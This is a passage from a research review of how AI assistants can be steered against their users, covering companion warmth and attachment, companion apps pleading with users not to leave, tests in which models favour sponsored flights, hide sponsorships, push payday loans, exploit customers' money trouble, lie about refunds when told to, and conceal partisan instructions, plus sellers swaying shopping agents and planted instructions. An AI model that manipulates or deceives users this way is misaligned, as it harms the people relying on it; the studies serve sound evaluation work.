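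By the end of the week, participants were more comfortable asking the chatbot for advice than asking a friend, an expert or an acquaintance. In two of the three groups, they had also become less comfortable asking other people. This didn't happen in the third group, whose chatbot worked from a questionnaire, possibly because that chatbot came across as more machine-like. These results are relevant to how the tenant's assistant compares with her sister, a question the surveys on trust didn't answer. However, people may be comfortable asking a chatbot without believing its answers, and because every participant used one, the researchers can't be sure that the chatbots caused the change.

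### Attachment to companions

In a longer trial, researchers at Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute had 2,028 British adults talk to a model for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025, *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*). The researchers varied how hard the model tried to form a relationship by using a steering vector, a pattern of numbers added to the model's internal activity that strengthens or weakens a trait by a chosen amount. At the lowest setting the model was cold and formal, and at the highest it joked, claimed feelings and told users about itself. A developer could adjust a companion this way without leaving anything in the system prompt for a user or auditor to find.

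The warmer models made people more attached. On 100-point scales, users felt about 10 points better understood by them than by the colder models and were 6 points sadder when conversations ended. Reliance, which included acting on the AI's advice, rose by less than 3 points. The topic of conversation affected reliance more, raising it by almost 9 points when people discussed personal troubles rather than British policy debates. So a developer who made a model warmer would increase users' attachment more than their reliance on it.

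The warmer models' lead over the colder ones in how engaging people found them also shrank, from 11 points at the start to 4 by the twentieth session. Yet users' sadness at parting grew over the month, and those who had used warmer models were more eager to use AI companions in future. About 23% of participants showed signs of wanting the AI more while liking it less. Kirk and colleagues estimate that for every 23 people given a warm model instead of a cold one, one more would show this pattern. A month of daily conversations with the warmer models brought no detectable benefit to mental health or social life.

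Attachment peaked at a moderate level of warmth, and the warmest model put some people off. The researchers placed a hundred existing models on the same scale and found that the typical 2025 release was about halfway between neutral and that peak. Models had been getting warmer since 2023. About a third of the participants had used AI for company or emotional support in the previous year, mostly general-purpose products such as ChatGPT. The developer of an ordinary assistant therefore has some of the same power over users' attachment as the maker of a companion.

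Some users may also be more susceptible to influence than others. *The User-In-Context Framework* (2026) describes a four-week trial by the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI in which people who trusted the chatbot more at the start later showed greater emotional dependence. If trust leads to dependence, a controller's influence would be concentrated in a minority of users, and an average across all users would understate the influence on that minority.

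### What companions do when users say goodbye

Some companion apps pressure users to stay. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, audited six popular apps by having GPT-4o play a user who chatted briefly and then said goodbye. In five of the apps, 374 of 1,000 replies contained emotional manipulation, such as a complaint about leaving too soon or a plea not to go. The rate ranged from 13.5% at Chai to 59% at PolyBuzz. The sixth app, Flourish, a well-being app owned by a public benefit corporation, produced none in 200 replies.

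The difference between Flourish and the other apps suggests that companions can work without pressuring users to stay when they say goodbye. It doesn't show that the other companies planned this pressure, because several of the apps host characters written by users, and a model playing a possessive lover may just be following its character. Whether or not they planned it, the companies profit from longer sessions, so they have little reason to remove the behaviour.

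To test whether these appeals work, the researchers had 1,161 people talk to a companion for 15 minutes and say goodbye, then randomly varied the companion's reply. People could leave at once or stay for up to ten more minutes. The last column of the table comes from a separate experiment in which other people read the exchange and rated how likely they would be to stop using the app.

| Reply to the user's goodbye | Extra time (seconds) | Extra messages | Intention to quit the app |
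|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral farewell | 16 | 0.23 | 46 |
| Hint that it has one more thing to say | 98 | 3.60 | 43 |
| Role-play of grabbing the user's arm | 63 | 1.59 | 74 |
| Demand for an answer | 55 | 1.46 | 60 |
| Complaint that the user is leaving already | 43 | 0.98 | 48 |
| Plea that it exists only for the user | 42 | 0.93 | 70 |

All five appeals kept people longer, but the plea meant to make them feel guilty had the weakest effect and was among the most resented. Guilt didn't explain why anyone stayed. People who received the hint stayed mainly out of curiosity, and the more aggressive replies drew angry answers. Many people were also just being polite. Of those whose further messages the researchers examined, three-quarters repeated that they were leaving. Guilt might work better in a relationship that has lasted months. In interviews for *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* (2026), companion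 users described feeling pressure to reassure their companion and stay in the relationship, and one woman's companion constantly asked her to say she loved it.

Hinting at one more thing was by far the most effective tactic, and it made people no more likely to want to quit. In the field experiment on basic income, by contrast, more influence came with more suspicion. A company may therefore be able to keep people talking without arousing the suspicion that political argument would. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, distinguishes persuasion, which gives people reasons they can examine, from manipulation, which bypasses their judgement. A hint that something interesting is coming contains no reasons for people to examine, so they have little to resist.

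Still, the gain in these experiments was only about a minute and a half of attention. More time with users gives a controller more chances to influence them, and the stealth experiment had too few. But De Freitas and colleagues didn't test whether people who stay longer also become easier to convince.

### Beliefs and values in the long-term studies

The trials of personalisation and companionship mostly measured attachment, reliance and well-being. *How AI Companionship Develops* (2025), which followed users over time, also focuses on the intensity of the relationship, attachment and dependence. The only changes in belief these studies found were in beliefs about AI.

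The most striking change was in the trial by Kirk and colleagues. After a month with a warm model, people agreed more that AI systems really are conscious and have feelings, by about 5 points out of 100 compared with users of the colder models. A single conversation had no such effect a month later. Repeated exposure therefore seems to have mattered, unlike in the basic income experiment, and it changed a general belief that could affect people's views on whether AI deserves rights. The change came from the model's ordinary manner, without any instruction to argue for a position. But a chatbot that talks about its feelings is evidence about AI, however poor, and is not evidence about other subjects, such as landlords, so there is no reason yet to expect a friendly manner to change beliefs about those.

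Akbulut and colleagues found that after five days, participants considered it more acceptable for people in general to seek friendship from chatbots and share intimate details with them. These are judgements about how people should live, so they are closer to values. But the study had no group that went without a chatbot, so the change could have come partly from answering the same questions twice.

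Accounts from users show how companions might begin to influence their other values. *From Reliance to Overreliance* (2026) describes people who treat their companion's advice as reliable throughout a conversation, including a participant who turned to hers for advice about her relationship with her mother. Another study, summarised in *The User-In-Context Framework*, linked attachment to companions with a less clear sense of self, though the reason may be that people who are unsure of themselves become attached more easily. In *Breaking Up is Hard to Do*, a woman recalled that when her parents opposed her going to a concert, her companion told her they might not understand how precious that kind of emotional fulfilment was to her. The remark sets her happiness against her parents' wishes, but an interview can't establish whether it changed how she weighed the two.

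## Tests of models told to favour a sponsor over the user

The field experiment by Velez and colleagues needed thousands of participants and months of work. Testing a model without human participants is far cheaper. Researchers put a sponsor's wishes in the system prompt, send the model scripted requests from an invented user, and count how often the replies serve the sponsor at the user's expense. These tests can't show whether anyone would take the advice, but they do show whether an operator can get a slanted assistant by asking for one, and how much that depends on the developer who trained the model.

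### The flight test

In *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) had 23 models act as the assistant on a flight-booking site. The system prompt said that the site had sponsorship deals with a few airlines and suggested giving their flights priority, but left the decision to the model. The user then asked for help choosing between two flights, one from a sponsor and the other about half the price. The researchers picked the sponsoring airlines at random for each trial, so the airlines' reputations can't explain the average result.

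Eighteen of the 23 models recommended the more expensive flight more than half the time. Grok 4.1 Fast did so in 83% of trials, GPT-5.1 in 50%, Gemini 3 Pro in 37% and Claude 4.5 Opus in 28%. Two rewordings of the instruction made no detectable difference. With the same sponsor and system prompt, a traveller would get the more expensive recommendation about three times as often on a site running Grok 4.1 Fast as on one running Claude 4.5 Opus.

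The requests also contained clues to how well off the user was, such as an occupation. On average, models recommended the sponsored flight to richer users 64.1% of the time and to poorer users 48.6% of the time. When models reasoned before answering, the rate for richer users rose by 17.5 percentage points, while the 9-point fall for poorer users was within the margin of error. A higher fare hurts a rich traveller less, but the operator's instruction treated all customers alike, so reading the system prompt would not have revealed the difference.

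To separate the user's loss from the site's gain, Wu and colleagues stated the commission rate (1%, 10% or 20%) and the user's wealth (from $400 to $200,000), and fitted this equation to the recommendations:

Log-odds of recommending the sponsored flight = α + β·(c₁ − c₂)/w + γ·r·c₂

Here c₁ is the cheaper fare, c₂ the sponsored fare, w the user's wealth and r the commission rate. The baseline tendency is α, while β measures the response to the user's loss and γ the response to the site's commission. An extra $750 is a quarter of the wealth of a user with $3,000, but less than half a percent for one with $200,000. Most models responded to that difference. Their response to the commission was less consistent, so they don't seem to have been maximising the site's earnings. Apparently they favoured whatever the system prompt favoured by default, but did so less when the user was poor. Even when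 a user could afford only the cheaper ticket, models recommended the more expensive one 21% of the time.

### Undisclosed sponsors and payday loans

The flight test covers one of seven conflicts of interest that Wu and colleagues identified. They based the list on the philosopher Paul Grice's rules for cooperative conversation and on American regulation of deceptive advertising. The rates for praise, disclosure and price in this table cover only replies that mentioned the sponsored flight.

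| Situation | What serves the company | How often some models did it |
|---|---|---|
| Two similar products, one sponsored and dearer | Recommending the dearer one | Grok 4.1 Fast 83%, Claude 4.5 Opus 28% |
| The user asks to buy from a company that isn't a sponsor | Bringing up a sponsor's product | Grok 4.1 Fast 100%, GPT-5.1 88% |
| The model describes both products | Lying, or praising the sponsored one more | Grok 4.1 Fast 96%, Claude 4.5 Opus under 5% |
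| The user might be wary of a sponsored product | Not disclosing the sponsorship | Claude 4.5 Opus 98%, GPT-5.1 89% |
| The sponsored product has a flaw (here, its price) | Leaving the flaw out | Qwen 3 Next 24%, Claude 4.5 Opus 0% |
| The model can do the task itself (here, a maths problem) | Promoting a paid service | Grok 4.1 Fast 47%, GPT-5.1 0% |
| The sponsor's product is likely to harm the user | Recommending it anyway | GPT-5.1 71%, Claude 4.5 Opus 1% or less |

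The researchers found no false statements about either flight. The models slanted their answers through praise and omission, as in the book-buying experiment by Salvi and colleagues. Claude 4.5 Opus was the least likely of the leading models to recommend the sponsored flight, but when it mentioned one, it almost never said that the airline was a sponsor. Disclosure might not have protected anyone, since labels did little for the book buyers, but without it users have no reason to be on guard.

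In the last situation, a user in serious financial trouble asks for advice, and the system prompt tells the model to promote payday lenders, which offer short-term, very expensive loans. The prompt limited this to cases where it was "necessary for the user's benefit", but nine of the ten models in this test recommended the lenders more than 60% of the time. GPT-5.1 did so although it had never promoted a study service to a student with a maths problem, so a model's good conduct in one kind of conflict evidently doesn't reliably predict its conduct in another.

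### A replication, and a user who asks for a table

Maier, Sopa and colleagues (2026), in *Just Ask for a Table*, repeated the tests on ten open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, and on two older OpenAI models from the original set. Their first attempt went wrong in three ways that nobody could have foreseen from the published description. Both studies used a second model, the judge, to classify the replies. The replicators had capped the judge's answers at 64 tokens (fragments of words), and a judge that reasoned before answering reached the limit before it gave a verdict. As a result, the measured rate of sponsored recommendations was 4.7%, while the original results implied about 65%. Some models also returned their answers in a field that the program didn't read, so it stored blanks. Finally, the judge could see the models' private reasoning, which repeated the word "sponsoring"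 from the system prompt, and it counted this as telling the user about the sponsorship. The measured rate of concealment was therefore 3%, compared with about 96% in the original study.

These mistakes are a reason for caution about the whole method, since a researcher who made only the last one would have reported that models nearly always disclose their sponsors.

After the corrections, the open-weight models recommended the sponsored flight 46.9% of the time on average and the OpenAI models 53%. But the rates ranged from 17% to 81%, and only three of the twelve models went above half. So the finding that a mild hint often works has held up better than the finding that it works on most models most of the time. Maier and colleagues also report the same gap between richer and poorer users, but they ran only a hundred trials per model across all conditions, so they had little data on each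 group.

The payday loan result held up best. The two OpenAI models promoted a lender in all 200 trials, and the open-weight models did so in 958 of 1,000. The researchers counted a reply as promotion if it contained a lender's name or a phrase such as "payday loan", so even a warning against such loans would count. After reading 30 replies by hand, they estimated the rate of this error at below 2%.

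The researchers then had the user send one extra message, about thirty tokens long, asking for a neutral comparison table first. Sponsored recommendations fell from 46.9% to 1.0% among the open-weight models and from 53% to zero for the other two. The bias was evidently easy to override, because it is hard for a model to recommend a $1,300 fare after listing it beside a $600 one.

Asking for a comparison table takes little effort and works for a user who already suspects something, but such a user could also open another website. The traveller who trusts her assistant has no reason to ask, and the argument for the strong form of the claim is about her. The remedy also suits flights unusually well, because the model had both options in front of it and they differed mainly by a number. If the tenant asks for a table on the rent cap, somebody still has to decide which considerations to include.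 An operator could also instruct the model not to produce comparison tables, and the operator's instructions outrank the user's. Maier and colleagues hope that better-informed users and price-comparison sites will limit the damage across the market, but they concede that neither would help someone offered a payday loan.

### Newer models

GPT-4o recommended the sponsored flight less often in the replication than the original results implied, perhaps because OpenAI had changed the model in between. Such results go out of date quickly, and developers have since released several generations of models.

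*The Customer Never Sees the Goal* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models, some of them from 2026, on 540 everyday decisions with two options each. The researchers first asked each model for its recommendation with no instruction, and kept only the questions it answered consistently. Then they told it, in the system prompt, to get the customer to take the other option. The model's own advice served as the standard, so the researchers did not have to decide, for example, whether the cheapest flight was the best one.

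The nine open-weight models steered the customer towards the operator's option in 14% of replies without an instruction to do so, in 54% with the instruction, and in 69% when the prompt also offered the model 100 points for success. Google's Gemini models complied in about nine replies out of ten. The rate fell sharply across generations of OpenAI's models. GPT-4.1-mini pushed the operator's option in 67% of replies, GPT-5.4-mini in 31%, and GPT-6.1-sol in no more than 2.1%, however the researchers phrased the instruction.

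Each customer also revealed something about herself. One airline customer said that money was extremely tight and asked whether to take a $420 refund or a $150 voucher. Without an instruction to favour the sponsor, the model recommended the refund 20 times out of 20. With the instruction, it gave her lack of money as a reason to take the voucher. Jiang and colleagues compared customers who said they were short of money, or too anxious to think straight, with customers who said the opposite. Twelve of the 15 models used distress or money trouble as a sales argument more often than they used the opposite statements. In the newest Gemini model the difference was about 20 percentage points. GPT-5.4-mini used money trouble less often than its opposite, and told one customer who was short of money not to buy the seat selection it was supposed to sell.

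So an assistant may well use what it knows about a user against her, but it is unclear whether that works on people, and personal information added little in the political experiments. There is some evidence on how hidden instructions in general affect people. Jiang and colleagues describe a 2026 experiment by Sabour and others in which advisers running on GPT-4o had a concealed objective. The odds that people chose the worse option rose five- to eightfold, and they still rated the advisers as helpful. In *The Illusion of Choice*, a system prompt that told a model to reframe its evidence, combined with doctored sources, lowered the accuracy of people's decisions by up to 50 percentage points. Because the doctored sources contributed to that drop, it can't be attributed to the operator alone.

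Outright lying is a harder test of a model's obedience. *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) tested 18 models as customer-service agents for companies. Before each conversation, the researchers checked that the model knew what the customer was owed, such as a refund to her card, so a false denial couldn't be an honest mistake. They then gave the model either a business incentive to deny the claim or an explicit instruction to deny it and invent a reason. The figures below average the results for customers who began with high, medium and low trust in the agent.

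| Model | Lied with an incentive alone | Lied when instructed to |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | under 1% | under 1% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 2% | 37% |
| Grok 4.3 | 24% | 84% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 38% | 86% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 53% | 86% |

The customer was another AI, so its reactions are only a rough guide to a person's. Models lied about equally often to trusting and suspicious customers. But among the 11 models that lied most, lies told under an incentive succeeded 58% of the time with trusting customers, who checked less, and 18% of the time with suspicious ones. If people behave similarly, an operator gains most from a dishonest assistant when users have come to rely on it.

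Both studies suggest that the operator's power over users depends on the developer. A developer can remove most of this power by training its model to refuse, as OpenAI seems to have done with GPT-6.1-sol. But operators can choose their models, so the property-listings site that wants its assistant to oppose rent caps can switch to a model that is more likely to comply, or run an open-weight model on its own machines. Training a model to refuse therefore protects users of the developer's own products better than it protects everyone else.

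Outsiders may find it hard to catch such an operator from the conversations alone. Jiang and colleagues trained programs to spot replies that exploited a customer's situation, and the programs were right 79% of the time when given only the reply. It was much harder to tell whether an operator was behind a sales push when the model had been instructed to hide its goal and write like a neutral adviser. On 50 such replies, two human readers were right 56% and 66% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Programs trained on examples of hidden goals did a good deal better, so an auditor who can guess the operator's style has some chance of catching the operator.

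### Whom the assistant is told to serve

An operator can also tell the assistant whose interests to serve without mentioning any product. When Wu and colleagues told models to act only for the customer, only for the company, or for both equally, most moved in the expected direction, though many stopped well short of putting the customer first. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 Mini often recommended the sponsored flight more than 90% of the time even when told to serve only the customer. Claude 4.5 Opus, with extended thinking switched off, recommended it much less than before whichever side the prompt named. Perhaps any mention of competing interests made the two GPT models focus on the sponsor and made Claude more cautious about it, but the experiment can't confirm that.

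In *Whom Do AI Agents Serve?* (September 2026), Davood Wadi and Yu Ma varied the party a shopping agent acts for, according to Li's *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (2026). They report that the role itself biases how the agent treats sponsorship. A shopper who reads "your personal shopping assistant" on a retailer's site would therefore want to know whether the system prompt also tells the agent to act for the shopper.

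*Loyalty Capture* (2026) describes a similar case inside a company. In one trial, a chief executive's bonus depended on reaching a profit target that the company was about to miss by $30,000, and cancelling a research programme would save $75,000. The model did this arithmetic in its reasoning before it gave its recommendation. Models in these trials sometimes mentioned such a bonus openly and treated it as a business reason, when a careful human adviser would have called it a conflict of interest and set it aside.

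### Steering through the choice of questions

A shopping assistant usually asks a question or two before it recommends anything, and Li tested whether the choice of question alone could steer a shopper toward a sponsored product. In one example, a pair of headphones scores 9 out of 10 on sound and 4 on comfort, while a sponsored pair scores 4 on sound and 10 on comfort. Both have the same battery life. (Li doesn't name the first feature, so sound is a stand-in.) The assistant asks, "Which matters more, wearing comfort or battery life?" A shopper who cares mostly about sound truthfully answers that comfort matters more than battery life. The recommender then treats comfort as her priority and picks the sponsored pair. That pair scores 0.525 on Li's scale of how well a product suits her, when she could have had one that scores 0.760.

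Every step in that exchange was honest except the choice of question, and the part of the system that made the recommendation had no information about who the sponsor was. In 40 test cases, the recommender chose the sponsored product 40% of the time after a neutral question and 70% after a question designed to favour the sponsor. The slanted question left the simulated shopper worse off in 12 cases and better off in none. A third model was asked whether the recommendations fitted the evidence in the conversation, and it rated all 20 it examined as fitting. It identified the questions as one-sided when Li asked about that separately.

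A milder instruction, which told the questioning model only that the platform would benefit from a particular sale, changed nothing, whereas a suggestion was enough in the flight test. The shoppers and their preferences were also invented, and all the products followed one template. Li presents the result as a demonstration that the method can work and does not claim that any shop uses it. The model that wrote the slanted questions on request was GPT-6-sol, an OpenAI model of about the same age as GPT-6.1-sol, which almost never pushed an operator's product. Because these are different models, this is only a hint that training a model not to push a product may not stop it from asking a loaded question.

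The technique seems better suited to questions about values than to choosing headphones. If the tenant asks her assistant to help her think through the rent cap, it could ask whether she cares more about fairness to small landlords or about paperwork for the city. She would answer sincerely and reason from her answer, without tenants who lose their homes ever coming up.

An operator or developer that runs the model itself can also make it favour a sponsor without giving it instructions. *AdSteer* (2026) describes a system that adjusts the odds of each next word as the model writes, so that sponsored content becomes part of the answer. Tests that rely on system prompts don't measure this kind of steering, and an auditor wouldn't find it by reading the system prompt.

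Steering might even arise without anyone deciding on it. Travel sites commonly test a new version of an assistant on some customers and keep it if more of them book. *TourMart* (2026) points out that the booking rate rises in the same way whether the assistant finds travellers a better hotel or talks them into one that pays more commission.

### Political instructions

Far less work tests political instructions than commercial ones. Developers can change a model's political answers with a prompt, at least on questionnaires. *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (2026) cites research by Bućan and others, who found that when the system prompt contains a persona, the persona determines the answers, rather than the choice of model. In *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026), researchers told GPT-3.5-turbo to answer political questions as a Democrat or a Republican and to hide that it was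 doing so. Its answers shifted at least as much as when it could be open about the role, and its written reasoning never mentioned the party. The model is old, so the test is better evidence that concealment is possible than that current models would comply.

An instruction to be fair may be harder for a model to follow than an instruction to be partisan. Anthropic adds a request for political even-handedness to conversations on its own website. *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (2026) compared Claude Opus 4.7 with and without that text on matched requests from the two sides of political disputes. With the text, consistency between the sides rose from 39.3% to 50.8% for tone but fell from 64.3% to 52.4% for the amount of help, and the overall score barely changed. Extra training by the researchers raised the overall score to 78.3%, though they were testing their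 own method on their own measure. If that is right, instructions from a well-meaning operator can't fully remove a lean that comes from training.

A questionnaire also makes it easier for a model to express an opinion, because it asks for one directly, whereas the assistant in the basic income experiment seldom had an opportunity to give one.

An equivalent test for values would give the model an instruction such as "favour independence over family duty", then ask it about sick parents and loans to brothers. Researchers could count how often the advice changed, as they did with flight recommendations, but they would have no measure like ticket price for judging which answers had wronged the user.

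### Obedience and the developers' rules

The travel blog View from the Wing argues in *ChatGPT, Grok And Other AI Travel Agents Picked $1,500 Sponsored Flights* that the models did as they were told, and that this is what we want from AI. It points out that the flight test isn't evidence that ChatGPT or any other product is steering its users. It also objects that the researchers treated the lowest price as best for the user, when a well-off traveller might reasonably pay more for a better airline.

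The complaint about price has some merit for a single traveller but less for the averages, because the sponsoring airlines were chosen at random, and it doesn't apply to the tests by Jiang and colleagues. The point about obedience is partly right. A business has to be able to tell its assistant to sell its own products, and a model that ignored its operator would be useless to honest companies too. But obedience doesn't explain the payday loans, which the prompt allowed only where they would benefit the user, or why GPT-5.1 favoured the sponsor when told to serve the customer. Obedience is also a reason to worry about who controls an assistant, because if models reliably do what operators say, operators have the power that the strong form of the claim attributes to them, whether or not they have used it yet.

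OpenAI's and Anthropic's rules don't require their models to obey operators completely. OpenAI's rules bar some kinds of intentional deception, and Anthropic's constitution is more explicit. Operators may restrict what Claude does for users and adjust how it behaves, but they may not turn it against those users. Whatever the operator says, Claude should not manipulate users against their own interests, for example through false urgency or by playing on their emotions.

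By that standard, falsely denying a refund is clearly unacceptable, and so is using a customer's poverty to sell her a voucher. Recommending the more expensive flight is less clearly wrong. A shop assistant who recommends the shop's own brand hasn't turned against the customer, and most customers expect it. The missing disclosures seem worse than the recommendations themselves, because customers don't expect such favouritism from something that presents itself as a neutral adviser.

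Models don't always comply with these rules. When the operator instructed them to lie to customers, Claude Sonnet 5 did so in more than a third of cases, while Claude Opus 4.8, from the same company, almost never did. An operator might well choose Sonnet simply because it is cheaper. If an operator runs an open-weight model on its own servers, the developer can't see the model's instructions, so it has little means of enforcing any rule about them.

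## Attempts by sellers and campaigns to sway a person's assistant

The landlords' association can't write the system prompt of the tenant's assistant, but it can write pages for the assistant to read. The model of filtering left out such attempts by sellers and campaigns to sway the assistant itself. The tenant then gets only a recommendation in her assistant's usual tone, without the slogan or sales pitch behind it.

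Consumers look harder at a recommendation when they notice a commercial motive, according to research reviewed in *ChatGPT Can't Sell (And That's Probably a Good Thing)* (2026). An assistant that has taken in a seller's pitch may give no sign of the seller's motive, which may put its user off her guard. The seller doesn't need to control the assistant for this to work, so the easier assistants are to sway, the less likely the strong form of the claim is to be right.

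### What sways a shopping agent

A shopping agent is an assistant that chooses products for its user and can buy them. In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025) built a mock online shop and tested three models on nearly 4,000 pages each. Each page showed eight products in two rows of four. The researchers shuffled the positions, varied the prices and ratings, attached tags at random, and asked each model to pick something suitable for a typical person.

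From the choices, they estimated a weight, β, for each feature. If an agent would otherwise choose a product with probability p, adding the feature changes that probability to:

p·e^β / (1 − p + p·e^β)

With Claude Sonnet 4, the shop's "Overall Pick" tag had a weight of 1.06, which raises a 10% chance to 24.3%. Every product in the table below starts at 10%. The last two rows apply the formula to the published weights.

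| Change to the product's listing | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Sponsored" tag | 8.9% | 8.0% | 7.9% |
| "Overall Pick" tag | 24.3% | 19.9% | 42.6% |
| Rating higher by 0.1 stars | 15.4% | 20.3% | 16.0% |
| Move from the bottom row to the top | 27.4% | 24.0% | 13.5% |
| Same move, with a "Sponsored" tag | 24.8% | 19.8% | 10.8% |

All three agents were less likely to choose products tagged as sponsored. But sellers usually pay for sponsorship to get a better position, and with two of the agents, the position raised a product's chances far more than the tag lowered them. With Gemini, the shop's own "Overall Pick" tag helped a product far more than a move to the top row. With the other two, it helped slightly less than that move. A product with this tag could cost 65% to 138% more without losing any sales to these agents.

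Telling the agents to ignore position made little difference. The models also favoured different columns, and one update to Gemini switched its preference from the bottom row to the top. A seller who designs a listing for the current model may therefore lose the advantage when the model is updated, and the developer may not know that the update changed the model's preference.

Sellers can also rewrite their product descriptions. Allouah and colleagues gave a second AI the sales figures and asked it to make one product's description more appealing to the buyer's agent, without inventing features. That product's share of sales rose by 3 to 6 percentage points on average, depending on the buyer's model. Three-quarters of the rewrites had no clear effect, but one mousepad gained 22 points. Competing products kept their old descriptions, and the gains might shrink if their sellers used the same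 AI to rewrite them.

Plain boasting can sway an agent's choice of tools. Agents often pick tools, such as a weather service or an email sender, from public directories where providers write their own entries. In *Advertising to Agents*, Wang (2026) had two small OpenAI models choose between entries that differed only in praise such as "a world-class weather forecast tool". Four kinds of praise together raised the tool's share of choices by about 43 percentage points. A checkable fact, such as the forecast's resolution, did no better than a single superlative. Human buyers presumably discount such boasts, but these agents discounted them very little.

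Praise sometimes led an agent to choose a tool that couldn't do the job. When a tool's numerical limit was too low for the task, such as a 5 MB file limit when the user needed to handle 300 MB, praise raised the smaller model's rate of choosing it from 16% to 51%. Neither model ever chose a tool that covered the wrong region or language, however much the tool was praised, so praise seems to have worked only when spotting the mismatch took some arithmetic.

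Other models may be harder to sway. In an earlier and less controlled test of five models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose the entry with more sales language in 68% of trials, compared with 81% to 95% for the other four. A "Sponsored" label cut that share by 26 to 34 points in four of the five models. Labels did little to help people in the book-buying experiment by Salvi and colleagues, so agents may make better use of labels than their users do, as long as sponsored entries are labelled.

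### Agents that bargain with each other

A seller's own agent can adapt to the assistant it is dealing with, which a web page can't do. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes a trial market of such agents that the company ran among 69 of its employees in December 2025. Claude interviewed each employee about what they wanted to buy and sell. Their agents then haggled over real belongings with a budget of $100 each, and nobody could step in once the bargaining began. In the market whose deals counted, the agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000.

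Anthropic also ran three other markets for comparison without explaining how they differed. In two of the four, each person had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, the company's smallest model, instead of Claude Opus 4.5, its best at the time. Opus agents closed about two more deals per person than Haiku agents. For the same item, sellers with Opus got $2.68 more and buyers with Opus paid $2.45 less, a difference of 12% to 13% of the average price. The same buyer paid $65 for a broken bicycle when Opus was selling it and $38 when Haiku was.

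The participants didn't notice the difference. On a seven-point scale where 4 means fair to both sides, they rated deals by Opus 4.05 on average and deals by Haiku 4.06. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred the outcome Opus got them and 11 preferred Haiku's, a split that chance could easily produce. These people had two outcomes to compare, which someone with a single assistant would not have.

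People also could not make up for a weaker model with better instructions. Some told their agents to bargain hard, but this made no detectable difference to the prices after Anthropic adjusted for their higher asking prices. The stakes were low and the traders were colleagues, so in a market with professional sellers, a weak agent might do worse or its owner might check the prices more closely.

In the simulated negotiations in *The Automated but Risky Game* (2025), stronger models got better prices both as buyers and as sellers, but the seller's choice of model affected the outcome more than the buyer's. If the same is true of real shops, a customer who pays for a better assistant can recover only part of what she would lose to a shop with a good model.

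*When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026), a study of bargaining over supplies, found that a weaker model can do better for the buyer. Leaving out deals in which either side accepted a loss, buyers earned $3,349 per deal with GPT-4o-mini and $2,059 with the far more capable GPT-5.2. The stronger model tended towards an even split of the gains, which would have left a buyer who expected her agent to take her side about $1,300 worse off per deal.

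*Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025), a study by researchers at Microsoft and Arizona State University, simulated a whole market. Agents for up to 100 invented customers looked for a restaurant or a contractor and exchanged messages with agents for up to 300 businesses. When the search returned the three best matches, some of the models came close to the best possible result. More options made the results worse. With a hundred search results instead of three, the value that customers got in the restaurant market fell by 4% with GPT-4o and by 65% with Claude Sonnet 4. Comparing every option patiently is one of the main things an agent should be able to do better than a person, but these models did it poorly.

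The agents also accepted the first offer they received 60% to 100% of the time and hardly ever took the third. The researchers estimated that replying first gave a business a ten- to thirtyfold advantage, far larger than the effect of price or quality. The customers were invented, so the study can't show whether people would notice. A user who sees only the finished booking would have little evidence of the problem, because the better offer may have arrived after her agent had paid.

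Some of the businesses lied in their descriptions, claiming awards they hadn't won, making up reviews or warning of food poisoning at rival restaurants. GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash mostly ignored the lies, while GPT-4o and some small open-weight models paid the liars more often. Outsiders can also plant instructions for an assistant in web pages or in its stored memory. The leading models resisted these better than the others, though not always. Models seem to have improved faster at resisting outright lies than at resisting the influence of a quick reply or a good position on the page, perhaps because a quick reply doesn't look like an attack.

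### Advertisements inside the tools that assistants use

The researchers invented all of those sellers. To find out what real assistants encounter, Pouryousef, Montazer and colleagues (2026), in *Ads for Agents*, searched assistants' tools for advertisements. Many assistants reach outside tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard that Anthropic introduced in 2024. A business that offers a tool, such as a hotel search, runs a program called an MCP server, which describes the tool and the details it needs. The model picks a tool from these descriptions and sends the server a request. The server's reply is added to the text the model works from, which also includes the user's question, so the model reads any paid listing in the reply before the user sees anything.

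In November 2026 the researchers contacted 101,363 servers open to anyone and sent harmless queries to as many of their tools as possible. They found evidence of advertising on 579, or 0.57%. Most only mentioned paid content in their descriptions, but 226 returned advertisements when queried. Of 122,656 tools that people can install on their own computers, 52 carried advertising.

Even these low figures may overstate how aggressive the market is. Most of the advertisements traced to a tool's owner were affiliate links, which earn the owner a commission if the user buys something. The tool might have returned the same result, such as a hotel, without the commission. The researchers found sponsored items added by an owner on only nine servers, though they couldn't tell who had placed about two-fifths of the advertisements.

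The count also leaves out about 160,000 servers that required a login, whose advertisements only their customers can see. Nor does it measure use, since one popular shopping tool could reach more people than a thousand rarely used ones. Pouryousef and colleagues identified 173 advertising networks that sell placements aimed at AI agents or chat apps, so sellers evidently expect the business to grow.

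Disclosure was poor where advertising existed. Of 6,499 advertisements, 9.3% carried an explicit "sponsored" label, and 42.2% had neither that label nor any of the four other signs the researchers looked for, such as the advertiser's name or a reason for the selection. Of the links, 64.9% hid their destination, most often behind a redirect on the tool owner's own site, so an agent would have to open the link to learn where it led. Adding "buy" to a query on the same subject changed many of the advertising links but not how much each tool disclosed.

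Even if the server's reply labels an advertisement, the user may never see the label. American and European advertising rules rely on people seeing the label beside the advertisement, but here the label is only text in the model's input, and the model can leave it out of its answer. Models often leave out such disclosures, judging by the flight test, in which Claude 4.5 Opus hardly ever mentioned that an airline was a sponsor. The advertisements that OpenAI sells in ChatGPT avoid this particular problem because they appear separately, below the answer.

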